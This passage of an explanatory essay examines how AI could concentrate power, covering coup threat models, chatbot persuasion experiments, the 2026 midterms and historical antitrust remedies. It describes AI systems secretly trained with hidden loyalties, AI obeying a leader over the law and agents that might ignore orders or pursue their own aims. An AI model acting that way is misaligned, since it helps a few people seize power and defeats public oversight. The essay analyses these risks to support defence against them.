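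If the theory is right, AI companies' spending on lobbying should rise in 2027, after Democrats take control of Congress. Higher spending alone would not confirm the theory. The new Congress would also have to pass much the same AI laws as the old one would have.

### Three routes to extreme concentration

Bénabou and Acemoglu and Robinson describe societies in which many people keep some political power. 80,000 Hours considers a more extreme possibility, in which a handful of people make all the important decisions about the future. It describes three routes:

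- **Seizure of institutions.** A small group uses AI to take over a government, an army or a leading company.
- **Overwhelming wealth.** A company or country becomes so rich that it can buy influence over existing institutions or ignore them.
- **Interference with public understanding.** Secrecy, biased AI advice or manipulation stops people from noticing what is happening and acting together against it.

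Each route makes the others easier. A group that seized a government could give itself contracts and control the news. A very rich company could fund politicians who would later put its people in charge of the army's AI. A public that relied on biased advice might accept both.

In the most extreme version of the wealth route, one country or company outgrows the rest of the world combined. 80,000 Hours thinks it would have to start with more than half of world output, be willing to sacrifice some of the gains from trade, and be disciplined enough internally to stop the technology from spreading. No country now produces more than a quarter of world output. A country attempting this would also have to persuade its companies to give up foreign customers, which would be difficult when they need revenue to pay for their next data centres.

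### Staff who can refuse an order

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent troops and tanks into Moscow to reverse Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms. They needed other people to carry out their orders, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that if AI systems replaced soldiers, officials and engineers, a leader could give an illegal order without needing many people to carry it out. They worry about AI that openly obeys one leader rather than the law, AI with a secret loyalty that its developers trained into it, and a small group's exclusive access to the most powerful systems. Hadshar also wrote the 80,000 Hours essay, so the two works are not independent support for the same view.

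An illegal order is easier to block when it needs many people's cooperation. If 20 officers must cooperate and each has a 90% chance of obeying, the chance that all of them obey is only 12%. If AI replaces 18 of them and always obeys, the chance rises to 81%. Real officers don't decide independently, since each watches what the others do, and this can help a coup as well as stop it. As 80,000 Hours notes, 10 soldiers carried out Ghana's coup in 1981, and 60 troops removed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967. In such cases, the plotters mainly need everyone else to stay out of the way. AI could help them by replacing the people who might otherwise intervene.

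AI could also make a coup harder. If a developer trained the army's AI to refuse illegal orders, and the training worked, every copy would refuse, including those commanded by the plotters' followers. But if the AI had a hidden loyalty, every copy would share it. Researchers have already trained models to have hidden objectives, though 80,000 Hours describes these as basic and easy to detect.

No large army has yet replaced most of its soldiers or officers with AI, and coups almost never happen in mature democracies. The danger is that a government could automate these jobs before it can reliably check whom the AI will obey.

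### How far chatbots move political opinions

The route through public understanding is easier to study because researchers can run experiments on it now. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest such study so far, three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average when the model was trying to persuade them.

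The most persuasive ordinary model in their comparison, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved opinions by 11.8 points relative to a control group. Someone who moves from 30 to 42 still disagrees, so this figure is not the percentage of people who switched sides. In the first experiment, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later.

Hackenburg and colleagues also measured what made models more persuasive.

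| Change | Extra effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much training compute | 1.6 |
| A later version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Picking the most promising of at least 12 replies, in open-weight models | 2.3 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

The small effect of personal information is evidence against the common fear that AI will manipulate people mainly by tailoring arguments to each person. The modest effect of compute also suggests that the owners of the largest models won't have a monopoly on persuasion. When the researchers used a separate model to pick the best replies, a small open-weight model that can run on a laptop became about as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o.

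Anyone can make a persuasive chatbot, but the leading companies are among the few that can get hundreds of millions of people to talk to one every week. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so a campaign that cared only about winning would have reason to use those methods despite the additional false statements.

Opinions about candidates may be harder to change than opinions about particular policies. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) covers the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, 2,306 people talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The Harris chatbot moved people who favoured Trump about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, people who initially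 opposed the chatbot's candidate moved by about ten points.

These effects are larger than researchers usually find for video advertisements. But Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the results may not carry over to a real campaign. Participants also pay attention to the chatbot for several minutes, while a voter at home can close the chat.

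Other experiments found no special advantage for chatbots. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared conversations with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. Across three issues, the two had almost identical effects. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues, by contrast, found conversations 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word text. So a conversation may persuade better than a short text but no better than a good video.

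*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that a chatbot persuades people less when they think it is biased. An AI company that trained its chatbot to defend the company's interests could therefore lose influence as soon as users found out, but this offers less protection against a bias nobody notices.

### What voters used AI for in 2026

In AP-NORC's October 2026 survey, 21% of American adults said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue before the midterms. Suppose every chatbot had secretly favoured the same candidate and moved all of these people four points toward that candidate on a 100-point scale. If 40% of the effect lasted until election day, average opinion among all adults would have shifted by about a third of a point. That could matter in a very close race, but it would be far too small to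 keep anyone in power permanently. The effect would grow if more people relied on AI, and shrink if competing chatbots favoured different candidates.

Ordinary mistakes were a more immediate problem. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) describes a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of their answers about how, when or where to vote were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got similar results on the website.

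A wrong deadline can keep someone from voting, whatever the company intended. The test gave no sign that the errors favoured one party or the AI industry, so they are evidence that voters rely on an imperfect source, not of a plan to control them.

### The steps that all have to hold

For a small group to gain lasting control through AI, at least five things would have to happen:

1. AI becomes capable enough to replace most of the people on whom the group would otherwise depend.
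2. The group gets AI that its rivals can't match or quickly copy.
3. It turns this advantage into control over money, force or public decisions.
4. Courts, legislatures, voters, rival companies and other countries fail to stop it.
5. The control survives after the original advantage has gone.

If each step had a 50% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the whole sequence would have a 3% chance. At 80% each, the chance would be 33%. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and the later ones may be higher than they seem today, because a group that had already completed the first three steps would be much harder to stop. There may be other paths. For example, a president who already commands the army could skip part of the third step.

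The evidence is strongest for parts of the first two steps, though several companies remain close to the frontier. There is much less evidence for the last three.

80,000 Hours points out that no company earns as much as 1% of world output. Walmart has the largest revenue, at $680 billion, or about 0.6% of the $110 trillion world economy. Even that overstates its share, because revenue includes the cost of goods bought from suppliers, while world output counts each good only once.

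OpenAI's revenue was running at about $25 billion a year in early 2026, or 0.02% of world output. To reach 1%, it would have to grow 44-fold, which would take about three years at 3.5-fold growth each year, though companies rarely keep growing so fast once they are large. By this measure, no AI company is anywhere near outgrowing the world, but that may not last long. Revenue is also an incomplete measure of power, because a company that ran the army's AI could be dangerous with much less than 1% of world output.

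### Why power may stay distributed

Almost everyone who is powerful today, including presidents, generals, judges, billionaires and foreign governments, would lose from extreme concentration, so they would share a reason to stop a newcomer despite their disagreements. The US government's treatment of Anthropic suggests that a state can act against an AI company within days, even when its army uses the company's product. Such opposition protects better against a takeover by a company than against one by a president, who directs much of the state's coercive power.

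AI may also turn out to be too weak to make concentrated power hard to reverse. There may be a limit to how persuasive any message can be, or using AI to improve AI may not speed up progress enough to give one developer a lasting lead. AI could even help citizens study a budget or compare thousands of comments on a proposed law.

A group that wanted to seize power with AI would need to trust it. After the break-ins by AI agents in 2026, someone planning a coup would have to worry that such a system might ignore orders, expose the plan or pursue its own aims. Better methods for controlling AI would reduce that worry, so progress on safety could remove a deterrent to coups unless developers trained their models to obey the law and not just their users.

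Finally, a society with two stable outcomes resists moving in either direction. In the numerical example, the more equal society absorbed a shock of 15 points and returned to where it started. Old democracies have survived wars, depressions and enormous private fortunes, so they may be far from the threshold, though nobody has measured the distance.

The people with an interest in stopping a seizure of power also have to notice it in time. A general can see tanks leaving a base without permission, but neither a general nor a judge can see that a company has trained its model to obey the chief executive unless someone outside the company has examined the model.

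## What has weakened concentrated power before, and what is proposed now

The United States has weakened concentrated private power at least three times since the Civil War. A few rich companies came to control the railroads, oil refining and the telephone network, all of which the country depended on, and public bodies eventually imposed terms on each industry. These cases are famous partly because the government won, so they can't show how often such efforts fail.

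### Railroads and the Interstate Commerce Act

In the 1870s, a farmer in Illinois or Iowa often had only one railroad nearby to carry grain to market. Railroads charged these farmers high rates and gave secret discounts to large customers. A short trip could cost more than a longer one on the same line, because railroads competed mainly for traffic between big cities. Farmers organised through a movement called the Grange, and several midwestern states capped what railroads and grain warehouses could charge.

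The Supreme Court upheld one of these laws in 1877, but in 1886 it ruled that states could not regulate railroad traffic that crossed their borders. The ruling put pressure on Congress to regulate that traffic itself, and Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act little more than three months later, in February 1887. AI companies that want to be free of state laws could likewise end up with a federal one.

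The act required railroads to charge "reasonable and just" rates and publish them, and it created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) to enforce the rules. The act did not let the commission set rates, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 1897. Railroads won 15 of the 16 rate cases that reached the Court by 1905. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who became attorney general the next year, advised a railroad president not to fight for repeal. He thought the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision of railroads, although that supervision was "almost entirely nominal".

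In 1906, Congress finally let the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) set maximum railroad rates. But in 1935 it put the trucking industry under the ICC, which then made it hard for new truckers to enter the business and charge less than the railroads. Economists often cite this as a case of regulatory capture. Congress removed most of these controls in 1980 and later abolished the ICC.

### Standard Oil

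By 1880, John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil refined about 90% of American oil, helped by secret discounts from the railroads. Ohio sued the company in 1890 and won, but Standard Oil moved its legal home to New Jersey, where the law allowed one company to own others. Independent refiners kept complaining. From 1902 to 1904 the journalist Ida Tarbell documented the company's methods in a popular magazine, and public anger grew.

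Standard Oil's executives gave $100,000 to Theodore Roosevelt's 1904 presidential campaign. His administration sued the company two years later anyway, and in 1911 the Supreme Court ordered it split into 34 companies.

The court-ordered break-up of Standard Oil made Rockefeller richer, because he received shares in all the new companies and the share prices soared. At first, many of these companies kept to their old territories and barely competed. Competition from new producers in Texas had already reduced Standard Oil's share of refining to about 65% before the break-up. The break-up helped innovation in at least one case, when Standard Oil of Indiana built a new process for getting much more petrol from each barrel of oil, which the old head office had refused to fund.

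The industry also kept its political influence. Congress gave oil producers a generous tax allowance in 1926, which the largest companies kept until 1975. Exxon and Mobil, the two largest of Standard Oil's successors, merged in 1999.

### AT&T in 1956 and 1982

AT&T ran most of the American telephone network and bought nearly all its equipment from its own subsidiary, Western Electric. In 1949 the Justice Department sued to make AT&T sell Western Electric. The Defense Department took AT&T's side because the company did important missile and nuclear work. A congressional inquiry later found that the attorney general had privately advised AT&T's lawyer on how to get a mild settlement.

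Under the 1956 settlement, AT&T kept Western Electric but had to stay out of most other industries and license its existing patents for free, including those on the transistor. In a 2020 study, Martin Watzinger and colleagues found that the free licensing led to a lasting increase in innovation outside telecommunications. They found no effect within telecommunications, where AT&T could still keep competitors from reaching customers.

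The Justice Department sued again in 1974, after a small rival, MCI, complained that AT&T was obstructing its long-distance service. The defence secretary asked the department to drop the case on national security grounds, but the official in charge refused. AT&T settled in January 1982 and gave up its local telephone companies two years later. Its share of the long-distance market fell from about 90% to less than half by 1998, and prices dropped. On the day of the settlement, the government also abandoned a similar case against IBM after 13 years.

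The local companies became seven regional ones, which soon began to merge. One, Southwestern Bell, bought two others, then bought AT&T in 2005 and took its name. It bought a third regional company the next year.

| | First major action | Strongest remedy | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads | Illinois caps rates, 1871 | ICC can set maximum rates, 1906 | 35 |
| Standard Oil | Ohio sues, 1890 | Break-up, 1911 | 21 |
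| AT&T | Justice Department sues, 1949 | Break-up takes effect, 1984 | 35 |

Companies with money at stake helped in every case. Grain shippers, independent refiners and MCI could supply evidence and pay lawyers long after most voters had lost interest. Some AI customers and rivals may do the same, but AI would change enormously in even a third of the time these cases took.

### The votes on data centres

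Like the farmers' early rate laws, the data-centre votes of November 2026 were local and mostly concerned costs that people could see. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, reports that voters sided against development in 40 of 41 contests, with the one exception in Harwood, North Dakota. Overall, 77% of voters rejected data centres, and more than half of the measures began with citizens' petitions. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, reports that restrictions in several Ohio towns passed with over 70% of the vote.

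Towns where residents organise a petition are likely to be more hostile to AI data centres than average. The difference may be small, though. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) cites a May Gallup survey in which seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community.

AI is the reason there were so many data centres to vote on, but it explains less about why people voted against them. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, local control and the speed of AI construction among voters' concerns. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day may still not want a huge building that raises their electricity bill.

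The votes could still slow AI development by limiting the supply of compute. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoriums, statewide as well as local, could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity. A single town's ban mostly moves a project elsewhere and gives residents no influence over the models the company trains there.

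### What part AI played in the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress on the same day. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) counts 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats for them, with a few races still undecided. The law firm thinks many factors drove the result but calls AI a "newly prominent" issue. Hashim similarly concludes that AI did not decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

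The poll results seem to differ widely. Hashim reviewed two pre-election polls with Irwin and Ford in *Was this the AI election?* (2026). *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports a third, by the Republican firm Cygnal, and *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) cites NBC's exit poll.

| Poll | What voters answered | Share choosing AI or data centres |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena | The most important issue for their vote | Under 0.5% |
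| Cygnal | What drove their vote | 1% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | The country's most important problem | 3% |
| NBC exit poll | Whether it was a crucial or major factor | 56% |

These results are compatible. A voter who cares most about grocery prices will name those when allowed only one answer, but can also call data centres a major factor when asked about them separately. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) relied on exit polls that asked the separate question. Those polls show that the issue mattered to many people, but not whether many would have voted differently without it.

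Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans it counted as defeated had strongly supported AI. That is weak evidence that AI cost them their seats, because Republicans in Congress generally supported data centres and were losing that year anyway. A better test would compare similar Republicans in similar districts who held different views on AI.

Candidates thought campaigning on AI could help them. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a report that Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres. Hashim and his colleagues think AI had a small effect, mainly by adding to worries about corruption, jobs and electricity bills. Without AI, the same events could still have produced a large Democratic win, but probably not the same interest in regulating AI.

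### What the new Congress can do

From 3 January 2027, Democrats can issue subpoenas (legal orders to testify or hand over documents) without Trump's signature. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the investigations that lawmakers have promised. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House, has promised one into Nvidia and the Commerce Department. The law firm WilmerHale also expects questions about how developers test models before release, how the military uses AI, and whether the government's own AI testing centre has enough staff and independence.

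A hearing provides some of the accountability that critics say is missing by making executives and officials explain themselves to an elected body. Its consequences are less certain. Morrison Foerster's *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026) warns that subpoenas are hard to enforce and that most disputes end in a negotiated compromise. When someone defies a subpoena, Congress usually has to either ask Trump's Justice Department to prosecute or file its own lawsuit, which can take years.

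Passing a new law is harder. With 55 senators, Democrats would need five Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require in the Senate. To override a veto, they would need 12 Republican senators and about 34 House Republicans if everyone voted. Hashim still expects a law in early 2027 requiring government testing and approval of the most powerful models. He thinks members of Congress fear the industry's super PACs less since those groups' losses, and that Trump may want to change course.

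Democrats also have to agree on what they want. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) quotes one party insider who said, "There is no plan." It describes progressives who want moratoriums and taxes, moderates who would rather negotiate benefits for towns with data centres, and others who favour audits or simple disclosure rules.

### Independent audits

Audits reduce what only the companies know, because an outsider examines a company's models and records and reports the findings. They weaken the loop only if somebody can act on those findings.

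A field experiment in India found that auditors reported pollution more truthfully when the factories they audited no longer chose or paid them. The state of Gujarat required factories to hire private auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the real level was higher. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, who published the results in 2013, changed this system for a random half of 473 factories by assigning the auditors at random, paying them from a central fund, and sending other inspectors to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less.

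The White House pact is closer to the old system because AI companies choose and pay their own auditors. Congress could require that auditors be assigned at random and paid from a common fund without settling any of the harder arguments about AI. But even an honest AI auditor would lack agreed standards comparable to the units everyone accepts for measuring pollution.

Democrats close to the AI safety movement support independent audits, and Illinois has already required them. According to Gage, the investors behind Leading the Future argue that regulation entrenches established companies and helps China. They are partly right about established companies, because a $5 million audit would cost 0.02% of revenue for a developer with $25 billion in revenue but 10% for one with $50 million. Illinois largely avoids this problem by applying its main requirements only to companies with more than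 $500 million in revenue.

An audit can also give false reassurance. Legislators may stop asking questions once an auditor has signed a report, even if the auditor could not check the most important claims. The industry's planned testing body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, could add to this risk because its founders would fund it and might also write standards that favor them over smaller rivals.

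### Competition policy

Competition policy tries to keep companies' free decisions from leading to concentrated power. A government could block mergers, stop cloud companies from favouring their own models, or make a dominant developer license its technology, as AT&T had to in 1956. Narechania and Sitaraman support such rules for the whole AI supply chain, while Goldstein and Salib would not yet apply them to models.

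Recent antitrust cases against technology companies have taken about five years to produce a ruling, roughly as long as the federal case against Standard Oil, which is slow given the pace of AI development. The Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020. A judge found in 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly, and in September 2025 he ordered it to share some data with rivals and restricted its exclusive contracts. He refused to make it sell its browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search. The FTC also sued Meta in 2020, but TikTok grew so much before the 2025 ruling that the judge found Meta had no monopoly.

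More competition would probably limit profits and give the government more suppliers, but it could also speed up the AI race. An agreement among developers to slow down together may count as an illegal cartel under competition law. Austin argues that the White House pact works like a "soft antitrust waiver" because it approves regular meetings about safety standards. But the administration can still threaten to prosecute agreements it dislikes, including one to slow down.

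Austin also points to the awkward position of FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who attended the signing of the pact and revealed the next morning that his agency was investigating several of the companies. Days later, Trump put him on a task force that manages the government's relationship with those companies. Antitrust law can therefore increase a president's power over AI as well as weaken its developers. Congress could reduce that risk by writing a narrow exemption for safety agreements that an independent agency has reviewed.

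### Publicly owned compute and models

Governments could also build their own AI. A good public model would make agencies less dependent on private suppliers, and the staff who trained it would understand the technology well enough to regulate it.

Switzerland has tried public AI development on a small scale. In September 2025, two public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model with public weights, code and documentation of its training data. Apertus shows that a public body can train a useful model openly, but it did not match the best private models of the time. In the United States, a federal pilot programme has offered researchers free computing time since 2024. Much of that time came from donors such as Nvidia and Microsoft, so the programme still depended partly on the industry.

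Public AI projects have far fewer resources than leading private companies. Britain's public AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, opened in 2025 and cost £225 million, or about $300 million. Anthropic's commitments for the year after September 2026 come to $70.7 billion, about 235 times as much.

But a public model may be useful even if it is less capable than the best private ones. In 1933, the US government created the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, partly as a "yardstick" for judging what private companies charged. An agency could use a model that is a year behind in the same way, to judge what a service should cost. It could also use the model for routine work that doesn't need the latest abilities.

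Even critics of the industry disagree about public AI. The AI Now Institute, a research group that wants to reduce the industry's power, calls for publicly focused innovation "without AI at the center", so it might prefer to spend public money on something else. Taxpayers may also reasonably object if the government buys billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's chips and gets a second-rate model.

The greatest danger of public ownership is that it puts AI under one leader's control. In 2026 the Pentagon could punish Anthropic for refusing some uses of Claude, but it had to do so in public and face the company in court. If a president appointed the head of a national AI laboratory, that person might never refuse the president. Placing the laboratory under universities or an independent board would reduce this danger. Publishing a model's weights would also prevent one leader from monopolising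 it, but nobody could withdraw the model if people learned to use it for cyberattacks or weapons.

### Shared ownership and revenue

Giving citizens a share of AI's profits would help protect them if AI reduced their wages. In 2021 OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed that large companies pay 2.5% of their market value each year, in shares, into a fund for all American adults. At valuations of $2 trillion for Anthropic and $1.4 trillion for OpenAI, their payments would be worth $85 billion a year, or about $320 per adult. That would help, but it would be far less than a salary, and it would shrink if investors lost confidence in AI.

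Alaska has tested a version of this since 1982, paying residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the payments had no effect on total employment, though more people worked part-time. The dividend was also easy to cut. When oil prices fell, Governor Bill Walker roughly halved the 2016 payment, to $1,022, and the state's supreme court upheld his decision. Residents could vote against politicians over the cut, but they had no legal right to the missing money.

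Progressives are the main supporters of this approach in Congress. In August 2026 the Democrats Greg Casar and Sara Jacobs proposed a tax programme to protect workers from AI. Companies may object that new taxes would leave less money for research, or that other countries won't impose them.

Sharing revenue could also make governments more reluctant to regulate. A treasury that depended on AI dividends would lose money whenever a safety rule slowed down the companies paying them. The US government has already taken a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, and Democrats are investigating a plan for it to receive part of the revenue from Nvidia's sales to China. A fund that held shares in the whole economy would depend less on AI, and trustees outside the government could vote those shares. Neither safeguard would stop a determined legislature from spending the money.

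### Citizens' assemblies and public input

Citizens' assemblies address the loop's starting point, the lack of public input into how companies develop AI. In a typical assembly, people chosen by lot to resemble the population hear from experts and discuss a question before they vote.

In 2023, about 1,000 Americans submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them for Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI experiment. The public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half. A model trained on the public's principles was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's, and it showed less bias in tests covering nine social categories. The experiment therefore weakened the practical objection that public rules would produce a worse model.

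Other companies followed, without giving up much control. In 2023, Meta and Stanford University brought together about 1,500 people from four countries to discuss how chatbots should behave. In 2025, OpenAI compared its Model Spec with the views of about 1,000 people around the world and changed some of the rules where the two differed, but it decided for itself which changes to accept. Anthropic's staff wrote the much longer constitution it published in January 2026 with comments from outside experts, rather than holding another public vote. On the scale used by Ovadya and colleagues, these exercises reach level 1 at most, since the company can interpret or ignore the advice.

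In 2024, Taiwan's digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 people and chose about 450 of them to discuss fraudulent online advertisements, many of which used AI-generated images of celebrities. The participants supported making platforms verify advertisers and, in some cases, pay for losses. The legislature passed a law along those lines within months. Taiwan showed that public deliberation can keep up with a fast-moving problem, although fraud is an easier subject than frontier AI because hardly anyone defends it.

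France's experience was less encouraging, and it suggests that an assembly politicians can ignore may leave its participants more cynical than before. In 2019 President Macron promised to pass on the climate proposals of 150 randomly chosen citizens "without filter". After he rejected or weakened many of them, the members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10.

Companies could use assemblies in a similar way. A developer might ask the public how politely a chatbot should refuse a request, then present the answer as democratic approval for everything else the company does. It could also choose the experts who brief the participants. An independent organiser could prevent some of this, though a legislature would still have to settle disputes and enforce the outcome. Austin thinks legitimate AI governance must be representative, transparent and accountable, and an assembly alone mainly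 provides representation.

The companies' own exercises have mostly dealt with how a finished model should behave. A public assembly could instead consider whether developers should automate AI research at all, and what safeguards they would need first. Its answer would have much more influence if Congress agreed beforehand to vote on it.
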